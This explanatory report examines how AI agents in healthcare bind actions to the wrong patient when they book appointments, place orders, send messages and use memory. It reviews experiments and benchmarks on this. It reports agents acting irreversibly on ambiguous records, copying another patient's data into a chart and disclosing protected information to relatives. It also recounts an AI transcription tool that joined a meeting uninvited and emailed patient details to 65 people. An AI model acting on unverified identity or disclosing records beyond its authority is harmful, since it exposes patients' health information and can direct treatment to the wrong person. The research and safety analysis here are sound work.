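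Refills are riskier than bookings because a mistaken refill can give a drug to the wrong person. AWS says that requests for controlled substances always go to a pharmacist. That rule doesn't cover many other drugs that can harm the wrong person, such as blood thinners and insulin.

A reassigned phone number can cause real harm on outgoing messages, but it matters less on incoming calls. If the previous owner's chart still lists the number, the first search finds the wrong patient, but the caller's birth date will almost never match the one in that chart.

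### What Amazon's test figures measure

AWS tested its phone agents on patients simulated by language models, with varied profiles and tasks. It reports that caller verification succeeded 92.3% of the time, insurance verification 88.5% and scheduling 78.2%.

None of these figures is a wrong-patient rate. The 7.7% of verifications that failed could include genuine callers the agent couldn't verify, callers it stopped trying to verify, and callers it matched to the wrong chart, but AWS doesn't break them down. A genuine caller who is passed to a receptionist loses a few minutes, while a caller matched to the wrong chart may never find out. An agent could also raise its success rate by checking less strictly, so a hospital comparing products should ask for the number of wrong matches separately.

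The simulated patients may also have been easier to identify than real ones. The test results don't show how many of them shared a phone number and birth date with someone else or called on behalf of a relative. Before the November release, AWS listed English as the only language its phone agents supported, so the 75-year-old in the ambulance case could not have used one herself.

### Patients' own agents

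Patients have begun to use AI agents of their own. Zocdoc, an online booking service, opened its platform to them in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). An agent has to register with Zocdoc and get the patient's consent before it books or cancels an appointment. The company says that traffic from AI agents has grown nearly 30-fold since July.

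Hospitals haven't agreed on how to respond to patients' AI agents. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, says they must either block these agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

An agent acting for the patient removes some sources of error. It can send a birth date as text, so nobody mishears it, and it will spell the surname the same way every time. But it probably has more information about its user than about anyone else, and the user may not be the patient. If a woman asks her assistant to find a dermatologist for her father, the assistant might fill in the form with her birth date or her phone number. The clinic could then create a duplicate chart for the father, or book the visit in the daughter's chart.

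These agents also weaken checks based on what the caller knows. Software that has a patient's phone number, birth date and ZIP code can answer a hospital's questions as well as the patient can, whether or not the patient asked it to call. Registration and consent, which Zocdoc requires, address whether an agent has permission to act for someone, but not which chart belongs to that person.

### Ordering a test

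Agents that place orders seem to be less common than agents that answer phones, but companies are moving in that direction. Heidi, whose software writes notes from recorded visits, launched a version in October that also carries out tasks (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*). Epic is looking at agents that would help with routine appointments (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). In August, Hughes (2026) reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to use an Epic AI tool that pulls information from records for outpatient visits.

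An ordering agent can identify the patient from the open chart, a work list or free text, and each source can lead to a different kind of error.

If a doctor starts the agent from inside a chart, the EHR can pass it the patient's identifier, so the agent doesn't have to search for the patient and can't pick the wrong name from a list. But if the doctor has the wrong chart open, the agent will work on the wrong patient too. The agent also needs a rule for what to do when the doctor opens another chart while it is still working. If it switches to the new chart, it may order the first patient's test for the second. If it stays with the first chart, it may put a request meant for the second patient in the first patient's chart. Software that records visits has a similar problem when a doctor forgets to end one recording before the next patient comes in.

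Hospitals may also give an agent a work list of patients to go through, perhaps overnight. Suppose a spreadsheet has 200 rows, each with a name, a medical record number (MRN) and the test that patient needs. Someone deletes the MRN in row 41, and the MRNs below it move up one row. An agent that places orders by MRN would then order the wrong tests for 159 patients, each time using the test meant for the person one row above, and would order nothing for the patient in row 41.

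If everyone on the list needed the same blood test, the other 159 would still get the right one. If the tests differed, nearly all of them could be wrong. An interrupted doctor usually makes one wrong-patient order at a time, whereas an agent working from a shifted list can place more than a hundred in minutes. A check digit wouldn't catch the error because every MRN is valid. Looking up each number and comparing the name on the chart with the name in the row would reveal the problem at row 41. The next section describes experiments on whether agents notice such mismatches without being told to look.

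A doctor might type an instruction in free text, such as "Repeat the potassium on Mrs Garcia in 12." The agent has to work out which Mrs Garcia the doctor means, and the bed number won't help if she has moved. The doctor's own patient list would narrow the search, but she may not be on it if the doctor is covering for a colleague. In a long conversation, "her" may refer to the last patient the doctor mentioned or to the one before. The agent can ask, but a doctor who gets a question after every instruction will soon answer without reading, as clinicians do with alerts.

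### Agents that use staff logins

The account an agent uses rarely limits it to one patient. Brinsa notes that in the Imprivata survey, 35% of organisations ran agents under a clinician's delegated identity and 16% used only service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person. Another 46% used both.

An agent that works under a doctor's login can normally open any chart the doctor can. If it picks the wrong MRN, the EHR normally won't block it, because the doctor is allowed to open that chart. Service accounts can have equally broad access. Amazon's connection to Epic uses a single backend account that must be able to open the chart of any patient who might call, so only the agent's own identity check limits it to the caller's chart. Some systems can instead limit access to one patient at a time, which a later section covers.

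Hospitals also don't always know which agents they have, so they can't always check how those agents identify patients. In the same survey, 72% of respondents said that staff at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without the IT department's formal approval. As Brinsa points out, this doesn't mean that 72% of the tools lack approval.

### Sending a message

A message can go wrong at more points than an order. To send a patient's test results, an agent has to open the right record, use contact details that still belong to that patient, choose the right recipient and write about the right patient. A mistake in any one of these steps can send one person's information to another.

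Contact details can go out of date without anyone changing the record. If a patient gives up a phone number and the phone company reassigns it, a text about a biopsy goes to a stranger, who can read it without giving a birth date as a caller would have to. Similarly, a teenager's results can reach a parent if they share a phone number. Messages in a patient portal avoid this because the account is linked to the patient's chart, although the notification still goes to an email address or phone.

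Password resets need particular care. Amazon's agent can send a verified caller a reset link by email or text. If it texted the link to an old number from the chart, a stranger could receive the link to reset the patient's portal password. Whether the stranger could get in would depend on what else the portal asked for.

An agent can also send the wrong information to the right patient. If it writes 50 similar messages in a row, it might leave a detail from one patient's message in the next. The recipient may notice another person's name, but is less likely to notice another person's cholesterol level.

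### The Ontario recording

A recipient list can fail on its own, as one did at an Ontario hospital. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario set out the facts in a letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

A physician left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of a recurring meeting where doctors discussed liver patients never removed him from the invitation. Contrary to hospital policy, he had used his personal email address for the meeting. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool, on his own device, and it found the invitation through its access to his calendar. The physician did not attend the online meeting on 23 September but, as Scassa writes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, "his AI agent did". It joined without notice and recorded the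 meeting.

Otter.ai then automatically emailed the 65 people on the invitation a summary and access to the transcript. The summary and transcript included seven patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. When the hospital asked the recipients to delete the email, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

This was a privacy breach rather than a wrong-patient error, because nobody mixed up two patients. The tool used a working link from an invitation that should have expired 15 months earlier, so no break-in was involved. The hospital found out only because the tool emailed its staff. If it had sent the transcript to the former physician alone, the hospital might never have known.

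The hospital asked the physician to have Otter.ai delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office told the hospital to ask Otter.ai directly, to delete the email from the 12 accounts, and to audit how it removes departing staff from calendar invitations. It also recommended a virtual lobby for every online meeting about patients, so that the host has to admit each participant by hand.

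## Do AI agents notice when the patient is wrong?

The mismatched names in the shifted spreadsheet would give an agent repeated clues to its mistake. In the closest published experiment, agents mostly missed similar clues that had been added to real hospital records.

### The copying experiment

In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a preprint from October 2025, Klang and colleagues used emergency department visits from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. An agent received ten visits by the same patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes from the visit headers into the patient's record, using one tool to extract a code and another to store it. If it was uncertain, it could store "UNKNOWN" or abstain.

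The researchers then repeated the task with one of the ten visits altered. In one version they replaced the whole header with another patient's, in another they changed one digit of the MRN, and in a third they shifted the patient's age. The six models made 1.2 million tool calls. If each visit took one call to extract the code and one to store it, that is about 60,000 batches, or 2,500 for each model on each of the four versions, including the unaltered one.

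The table shows how often three of the models flagged the altered visit.

| Model | Whole header swapped | One MRN digit changed | Age shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5-chat | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other three rarely abstained. GPT-4.1 did best of the three but still failed to flag another patient's visit about five times in six.

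GPT-5-chat left out answers in 12.6% of cases. It may have skipped some visits because something looked wrong, but models also skip items in long lists for other reasons. Hospital staff can't tell from an unexplained missing code that the file contains another patient's visit.

### Correct facts about the wrong patient

Klang and colleagues call this error "misbinding". The agent copies the right code into the wrong person's chart, whereas in miscoding it picks the wrong code for a visit.

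Suppose the swapped header belongs to a man who had an asthma attack, and the chart belongs to a woman who has never had asthma. The agent copies his asthma code correctly and stores it in her record. Anyone who checks the code against the header will find that they match, and will miss the mistake unless they also check whose header it is. The woman's chart is now an overlay, and the next doctor to read it may believe she has asthma.

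Software that answers medical questions can make a similar mistake about drugs. Many such systems retrieve documents and use a language model to write an answer citing them. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied answers that presented real evidence about one drug as evidence about another. Under the conditions most likely to cause this error, error rates across 13 models ranged from 8% to 87%, and models with extra medical training were among the worst. In a system already in use, they found the error in 7.8% of 740 drug and disease pairs, and in 13.6% of the pairs involving recently approved drugs.

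The usual automatic checks missed these errors because every claim came from a real document. A check that asked whether the cited evidence was about the right drug caught 98.7% of them, and 97% of its warnings were correct. The study didn't involve patients, so its rates don't measure how often agents mix up charts. But it does show that models can attach accurate information to the wrong subject even when asked about that subject.

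### How far the copying experiment can be trusted

The agents were told to copy codes, not to check identity. They could report doubts, but nobody told them what to look for. A person doing the same dull job might also stop reading the rest of the header after a few visits. In the English ambulance case, a pharmacy technician whose job was to compare two lists still assumed that the stranger's list was the right one.

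The two subtle changes are also harder to judge than the swapped header, which belongs to someone else and should always be caught. A wrong digit in the MRN or a wrong age could be a clerical error in the patient's own visit, in which case the code belongs in the chart. Ideally an agent would flag both, but copying the code would not always harm the patient.

The large number of tool calls makes the rates precise for this task, but the rates may not hold for other tasks. An agent that places orders one patient at a time may be more or less likely to notice a wrong patient than one that copies codes in batches.

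The models are also old. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat came out in 2025, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models, or with an added instruction to check that each visit belongs to the patient. Either change could make a large difference, and testing them would be cheap.

Newer models still seem to answer when they should hold back. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* has agents audit past hospital cases, some of which lack enough evidence for a decision. The 16 systems tested got between 65.3% and 76.1% of answers right, and all 16 too often gave an answer when they should have deferred to a person.

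AI scribes, which write notes from recorded visits, sometimes invent details of the patient's identity that they didn't hear. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three products in use, found about 49 distinct errors of this kind across 34 consultations. One product described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". In another consultation the name was inaudible, and the note called the patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug. None of the products had access to a patient record, which would have removed the need to guess. The researchers didn't count how often the scribes correctly left a detail blank, so an error rate can't be calculated.

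### Two records with the same name

The best recent evidence comes from outside healthcare. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 tasks such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when there were two reservations under that name. They varied what the agent's search returned, and tested 36 older agents and three of the newest models in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

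The table shows how often the agents went ahead with an action they couldn't undo. Except in the first row, going ahead was a mistake because either record could have been the right one.

| What the search returned | Older agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
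| The first of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were much better than the older ones at using a hint. When the search gave a count, the newest models opened the second record every time and then stopped. When it gave no hint, they acted almost as often as if there had been only one record.

If the search gives the same result whether there is one Sophia Silva or two, an agent can't be more careful when there are two. Zhao and colleagues prove this formally, and it limits how much an instruction to be careful can help. They added a line to the prompt that restricted the agent to actions the user's words clearly authorised. When the search reported how many records matched, this cut the rate at which the older agents acted from 54% to 9%. When it returned only the first match, the line made agents hesitate about as much with one record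 as with two, so it slowed ordinary requests without helping agents tell which ones were dangerous.

When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", the more reliable older agents acted 78% of the time instead of 65%, although their search result gave a count of two. But when users made a false claim about the record itself, such as that a folder was empty, agents usually checked it and stopped, and the share that acted fell from 67% to 28%. A doctor who tells an agent "she's the only Garcia on the ward" may therefore make a mix-up more likely, at least with an older model.

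In another test, the researchers used tau-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations for an online shop. In 87 of its tasks, they added a second customer with the same name and ZIP code as the person making the request. Tau-bench's search tool returns only the first match. When the added customer was the first match, 13 older agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed that customer's data in more than 90%. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

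Returning both customers reduced wrong changes to about 4–5%, but agents then often revealed one customer's details to the other while working out which was which. Hiding the house numbers reduced those leaks, but agents then read both street names aloud so the caller could choose. The search that worked best required the caller's street and returned an account only if the street matched. With that search, agents made no wrong changes and completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The simulated callers always gave their true street, so the test doesn't cover people who mishear the question or have moved.

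A clinic's phone agent faces much the same problem when it looks up Maria Garcia. FHIR's match operation helps only if the software between the records and the agent passes on every candidate. Zhao and colleagues examined 418 lookup tools. Among the general-purpose ones that limited how many records they returned, about two in five didn't indicate when there were more. Most of those tools return at least ten records, so a search that matched two Maria Garcias would still return both.

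### Memory that covers more than one patient

An agent can also mix up patients without opening the wrong chart if it remembers one patient's details while dealing with another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI office assistant that stores notes about one woman's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. When another patient with diabetes asks about medication months later, the assistant searches its memory for relevant notes, finds the first woman's and puts her details in the reply.

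To measure this kind of error, the researchers generated about 4,000 messages for an imaginary medical practice, with 13 overlapping patient storylines. After every 200 messages, they froze the agent's memory and tested it on the same 40 messages. They also tested the agent on each of these messages without memory. They counted a failure only when the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe part came from something the agent had stored.

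Failures generally became more common as the memory grew. Failure rates reached roughly 30% to 50% with designs that search widely through old messages, both in the medical practice and in a similar simulated university office. They mostly stayed between 10% and 20% when the memory was limited to recent messages. Memories that summarised old messages tended to do worse than those that kept the original wording, because a summary can merge details from different people.

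These rates are much higher than a real clinic should expect, because the researchers built their stress test from messages that had already caused a failure in a pilot run. Randomly chosen messages produced lower rates. The rates also include other failures, such as using an outdated address or making an unauthorized promise, so only some of the cases involve one patient's details reaching another.

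The AI model that judged the answers also flagged too many failures. A person reviewed 855 of the comparisons and found that only 81 of the 161 failures the judge had attributed to memory were real. The judge had missed none. For the medical practice, 62% of its warnings were correct, which would lower a measured failure rate of 30% to 50% to about 19% to 31%. In one case the judge flagged a reply for revealing information about a patient called Thomas Davis, whom the reply never mentioned. In others it flagged a person's own details, sent to that person, as a leak about somebody else.

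The judge's mistakes might explain part of the rise in failures as the memory grows, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the mistakes inflate every rate equally and so can't. The judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe answers that the agent wrote with memory, compared with 4.5% of those it wrote without. If a longer memory makes answers more detailed, false alarms could rise too. The 81 confirmed failures show that memory does cause harm, but how steeply failures rise is less certain.

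*GATEMEM* (2026) tests a different risk, that an agent shared by many people will tell some of them things they have no right to know. Its medical part has 21 simulated histories, each with about 15 people, such as patients, relatives and pharmacists. At certain points someone asks a question, and the agent has to answer or withhold the information according to that person's role. In one example, a relative asks whether a patient's chart is the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. The agent should refuse to say, but with one of the memory systems it confirmed the infection.

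The table gives results for the medical questions. A disclosure failure means the agent revealed protected information or didn't restrict its answer when it should have.

| What the agent uses as memory | GPT-5.4: disclosure failures | GPT-5.4: proper requests answered | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: disclosure failures | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: proper requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 10.4% | 91.4% | 10.9% | 87.1% |
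| A search of earlier messages | 25.0% | 64.8% | 12.5% | 63.8% |
| A search that also applies access rules | 10.9% | 37.1% | 7.8% | 37.6% |
| Mem0, a dedicated memory system | 28.1% | 38.1% | 16.7% | 40.5% |

Giving the model the whole history worked best overall, which seems to conflict with the finding that more memory causes more failures. The full history probably helped because it let the model see who said what and who was allowed to know it, while a search may return a diagnosis without that context. Processing the full history takes more computation, and the model still mishandled about one sensitive question in ten. Adding access rules to the search prevented many disclosures, but the agent then turned away many people who were entitled to an answer.

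The judging is more reliable here than in the other memory study. When people checked a sample, their results were within about one percentage point of the AI judge's. But many of the questions are attempts to get around the rules, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. The benchmark also gives the agent the true identity of the person asking. A real phone agent would have to establish that first, and any mistakes in doing so would add to the failures measured here.

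### What clinical benchmarks measure about identity

Developers usually judge clinical agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The main benchmarks provide little evidence of whether an agent can find the right patient.

MedAgentBench, from Stanford, has 300 tasks written by clinicians in a simulated records system. The tasks test whether agents can retrieve patient data, order tests and prescribe drugs, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. They generally name the right patient, so an agent can get a high score without having to choose between two people. Automatic grading can also miss clinical errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this by inserting faults into correct runs.

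*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is much harder, with 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists. The tasks take an average of 27 tool calls each, and the best model tested, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of them. But the instructions include the patient's identifier, and each task runs on its own server with only that patient's record, so the agent can't open the wrong chart. Even a perfect score would not show how a model handles two patients named Maria Garcia.

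Other benchmarks also preselect the patient. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) has 18,000 tasks drawn from 225 patients, but the agent reads only one patient's chart in each task. CliniCARE-Bench uses data on 364,627 patients, but its tools let an agent see only one at a time. This is reasonable for testing medical reasoning, because if the agent could open the wrong chart, it would be hard to tell why an answer was wrong. Some hospitals may also limit their agents to one patient at a time, in which case the software that selects the patient needs its own test.

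*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) might seem the benchmark most likely to test identity, because the agent talks to a simulated patient and can book appointments, handle prescriptions and manage the patient's profile. The researchers work at Amazon, whose cloud division sells the phone agents described earlier. They ran ten models through 1,200 scenarios and scored each conversation against 102 criteria in six areas: clinical safety, triage, accuracy in tool use, task completion, helpfulness and conversational quality. The strongest models failed only 1% to 3% of cases in clinical safety and tool accuracy.

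Identity is not one of the six areas. Some of the 102 criteria may touch on it, but the scores don't show how often an agent acted on the wrong patient. The simulated callers are patients seeking their own care, so none is, for example, a mother booking for her daughter.

Adding identity to these tests need not be difficult. Zhao and colleagues exposed a flaw in tau-bench's search tool by adding one more customer to each task. The flaw had never affected scores because no two customers in the original tasks share a name and ZIP code. No one appears to have published the same test for a clinical benchmark, using a second patient with the same name and birth date as the first.

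## Would agents raise or lower the number of wrong-patient errors?

No hospital, company or research group appears to have published a measured rate of wrong-patient errors for AI agents in use. ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*), but voluntary reports can't produce a rate. So any estimate has to start from how often people make these errors and then add assumptions about agents.

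### An estimate from the imaging figures

The number of errors that reach patients is roughly:

errors reaching patients = actions × wrong-binding rate × (1 − interception rate) + inherited errors

The wrong-binding rate is the share of actions that go to another patient's record. The interception rate is the share of those misdirected actions that somebody catches before they affect anyone. Inherited errors arise when an agent opens the right chart but the chart contains another patient's information.

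Kneifati-Hayek and colleagues studied orders for scans and found that clinicians placed 51.5 of every 100,000 for the wrong patient. Clinicians caught 98% of these errors, so about 1.0 error per 100,000 orders reached a patient.

The agent figures in this example are made up to show the arithmetic. Suppose an agent makes half as many wrong orders as clinicians do, about 25.8 per 100,000, and staff catch 80% of them. About 5.2 would reach a patient, five times as many as now. To do no worse than clinicians, the hospital would have to catch about 96% of the agent's errors. When staff catch 80% of errors instead of 98%, the share that reaches patients is ten times as large, so the agent would have to make one-tenth as many errors as clinicians to compensate.

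| Wrong orders per 100,000 | Share that staff must catch to match clinicians |
|---|---|
| 51.5 (clinicians) | 98% |
| 25.8 | 96% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 2 | about 50% |
| 1 | none |

The estimate of how many errors clinicians let through rests on three scans of the wrong person, so these thresholds are uncertain. If clinicians let through 6% of their errors, an agent that made half as many would break even with 88% of its errors caught. If clinicians let through 0.4%, more than 99% of the agent's errors would have to be caught.

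An agent might place as few as 2 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 if software selected the patient before the agent started. For example, a low potassium result could arrive from the laboratory with the patient's identifier attached and prompt the agent to order a repeat test for that patient. But if a doctor starts the agent from an open chart, much of the human rate of 51.5 per 100,000 could carry over, because the doctor may have the wrong chart open.

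The total number of affected patients also depends on how many orders an agent places. If the agent with 2 wrong orders per 100,000 placed three times as many orders as the clinicians did, staff would have to catch about 83% of its errors to keep that total the same.

A small pilot can't show which of these agents a hospital has bought. Even at a rate of 25.8 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, a pilot of 4,000 orders would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. To be reasonably sure that an agent's rate was below 1 per 100,000, a hospital would need to check about 300,000 orders and find no wrong-patient errors.

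### Errors already in the chart

Doctors and agents read the same charts, so false matches and overlays affect both. But a doctor who examines the patient may notice that an entry is implausible, such as a hip replacement in the chart of a woman with no scar, while an agent usually has only the chart.

If one chart in 1,000 contained another person's information, and one order in 100 placed in those charts relied on it, that would add one wrong order per 100,000. This equals the rate of all wrong-patient scans that reached someone in the imaging study. An agent that rarely opens the wrong chart could therefore make more wrong-patient errors by relying on errors already in the chart than by opening the wrong one.

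A recent experiment suggests that agents tend to accept plausible false statements in a record. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 48 made-up cases in a simulated radiology department. The agents had to write documents such as a summary of a finding and of who had been told about it. For 43 of the cases, the researchers also made a version with a misleading statement in one outside document, for example a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body.

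With only the system's ordinary checks, 19.4% of attempts led to at least one error that could have had immediate consequences for the patient. These were mostly errors made inside the right patient's record, because the checks included one for patient consistency. When agents made mistakes in the misleading versions, they had usually read the false information and misjudged it. They opened the altered document in 83% of attempts, whether or not they then made a mistake, and 58% of their wrong statements cited it.

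The cases were designed to be difficult, and no doctors attempted them, so we can't tell from the 19.4% whether agents do better or worse than people. None of the cases involved an overlay, but another person's entry in the patient's own chart would presumably look more trustworthy than a letter from another hospital.

Once an agent has written a wrong entry, other agents may act on it. A July 2026 commentary from the National Academy of Medicine argues that agentic AI connects parts of healthcare that used to be more separate and speeds up the feedback between them. If one agent writes the note, a second places orders based on it and a third messages the patient, the error may go through three steps before anyone who knows the patient sees it.

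### Why agents might make fewer errors

Agents don't get tired, and they don't switch charts because of a phone call or a nurse's question. An agent that requests a record by its number also can't click the wrong row in a patient list. The Swiss physicians in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* reported 65 selection errors. In one, someone uploaded a consent form for an operation to the wrong patient's file. In another, a different patient's record opened when the physician switched between sections. Software that attaches the patient's identifier to every tool call should prevent most errors like these.

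Software can also compare every identifier every time. The main argument against asking clinicians to re-enter a patient's details before every order is the time it takes. A program can compare the full name, birth date and MRN in a fraction of a second, and it won't start skipping the check after many patients.

However, the agents in *Clinical Agents Don't Care* mostly missed mismatched details, so designers have to build this check into the system rather than leave it up to the model.

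### Why more errors might reach patients

In the imaging study, the clinicians who placed the wrong orders caught all 148 intercepted errors themselves. An agent that picks the wrong medical record number at the start has no memory of the intended patient, and everything it reads afterwards will be consistent with the patient it picked.

Without those second thoughts, a hospital depends on the nurse, the pharmacist, the radiographer and the patient to catch errors. The imaging study didn't measure how many they catch, so 80% could be too high for an agent that acts without review.

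The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. An agent may never confuse a young woman with an old man, a mistake staff would soon spot. It is more likely to confuse two women called Maria Garcia who are about the same age and on the same ward. If an agent removes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, staff will intercept a smaller share of errors even if they check as carefully as before.

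Agents can also repeat one mistake many times. In the earlier example of a shifted spreadsheet, one deleted cell led to wrong orders for 159 patients. If an agent's only errors came from accidents like that, an average of 2 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 would mean one bad list in about eight million orders, so the hospital might see no errors for months or years and then 159 in one night.

The formula counts those 159 errors as if they were separate slips, but a large batch of odd orders is easier to notice than one, and whoever works out the cause can cancel the rest. This would help with blood tests ordered for the next morning, but not with messages the agent has already sent.

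### How much human review catches

The usual safeguard is to have a clinician approve what the agent proposes. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that this works only if the reviewer can spot the errors and actually does the review, and that published evidence on AI-written notes covers neither condition. No study appears to have planted wrong-patient orders among an agent's proposals and counted how many the reviewers caught. Studies of other errors give a rough idea of how many they would catch.

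One concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* puts overreliance on AI in diagnosis at the top of its patient safety concerns for 2026. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial that tested for automation bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

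Physicians who saw only unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, and those who saw the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably closer to 28 points.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

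In both studies, the reviewers had to make a difficult judgement. Checking whether an order is for the right patient is easier, at least for a doctor who knows the patient. But nearly a third of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, while a wrong-patient order might occur once in thousands of orders. Reviewers are probably less alert when almost everything they see is correct.

Studies of AI-written drafts give figures that are closer to an interception rate. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial at a children's emergency department in which clinicians reviewed 58 AI drafts and edited 48. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). Another review, *For the record*, reports a better result for notes produced by speech recognition,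 where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%.

The table applies these shares to the two imaginary agents and shows how many wrong orders per 100,000 would get past the reviewer, compared with the 1.0 that reaches patients now.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Agent with 25.8 wrong orders | Agent with 2 wrong orders |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, as with wrong abbreviations | 18.7 | 1.5 |
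| 82%, as with unsupported statements | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| 88%, as with speech recognition | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Nurses and pharmacists would catch some of the errors the reviewer missed, so fewer would probably reach patients than these figures suggest. But with review of this quality, the first agent would still be less safe than clinicians unless later checks caught most of the remaining errors. Good review of the second agent would leave fewer errors than there are now.

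The row that fits a wrong-patient order depends on what the reviewer knows. If a doctor has just seen a child with a cough and the agent proposes an ankle X-ray, the order will look as strange as an invented statement in a draft. If the doctor is approving orders for 40 of an absent colleague's patients, a routine blood test for the wrong patient will look as plausible as a wrongly expanded abbreviation.

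Reviewers' seniority and their distance from the drafting may also affect whether they catch errors. At NYU Langone in New York, residents edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries, while the senior doctors who read the notes afterwards found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The hospital has since added a link to every fact in the summaries. The links should help reviewers find invented facts, but they may not help with an overlay, because a link could lead to a real entry in the patient's own chart that describes someone else.

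### When the reviewer and the agent make the same mistakes

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 programs written independently to do the same job. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict, and one reason is that some inputs are harder than others.

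Amoei and colleagues give an example with invented figures for 1,000 diagnoses. The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI model in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, compared with 0.71% if their errors were unrelated. The clinician is therefore also wrong in a fifth of the cases the model gets wrong, and could catch at most 80% of the model's mistakes. Someone who assumed the errors were unrelated would expect the clinician to catch more than 90%.

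The same thing can happen with patient identity. Two patients with nearly the same name and age are more likely to confuse both the agent and the doctor who approves the order. The doctor's screen may also show only the chart the agent chose, which leaves the doctor with no independent information about who the patient should be, much like the staff in the English ambulance case.

This independence depends partly on whether the clinician or the model answers first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which an AI model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. With an ordering agent, the doctor could name the patient and the test before seeing the agent's proposal, though this would use up some of the time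 the agent was meant to save.

A hospital could instead use software to pick out suspicious orders for review, but when errors are rare, most warnings are false. Ghafouri estimated that if 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, only 25% of the warnings from the strongest AI judge would be correct. At the clinicians' wrong-patient error rate of 51.5 per 100,000, about one in 60 of its warnings would be correct. The judge looks for all kinds of errors, so some of the other warnings would be useful, but doctors who see mostly false warnings may well dismiss the correct ones too.

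### Bookings, orders and messages

An agent that books, orders and sends messages can make the same identity mistake in each task, with very different results.

| | Usual harm | Can staff undo it? | Who is likely to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking | A lost appointment or a delay | Usually, until the day of the visit | The caller, or the person who gets an unexpected confirmation |
| Wrong order | From a needless blood test to a fatal dose | Only until someone carries it out | A clinician who knows the patient |
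| Wrong message | A privacy breach, or a patient acting on someone else's result | No, once the recipient has read it | The recipient, who may not report it |

Agents that take bookings could well lower the number of wrong-patient errors when adults call about their own care, because the agent asks for three identifiers every time and has no list of names to misread. They may raise the number when people call on behalf of relatives.

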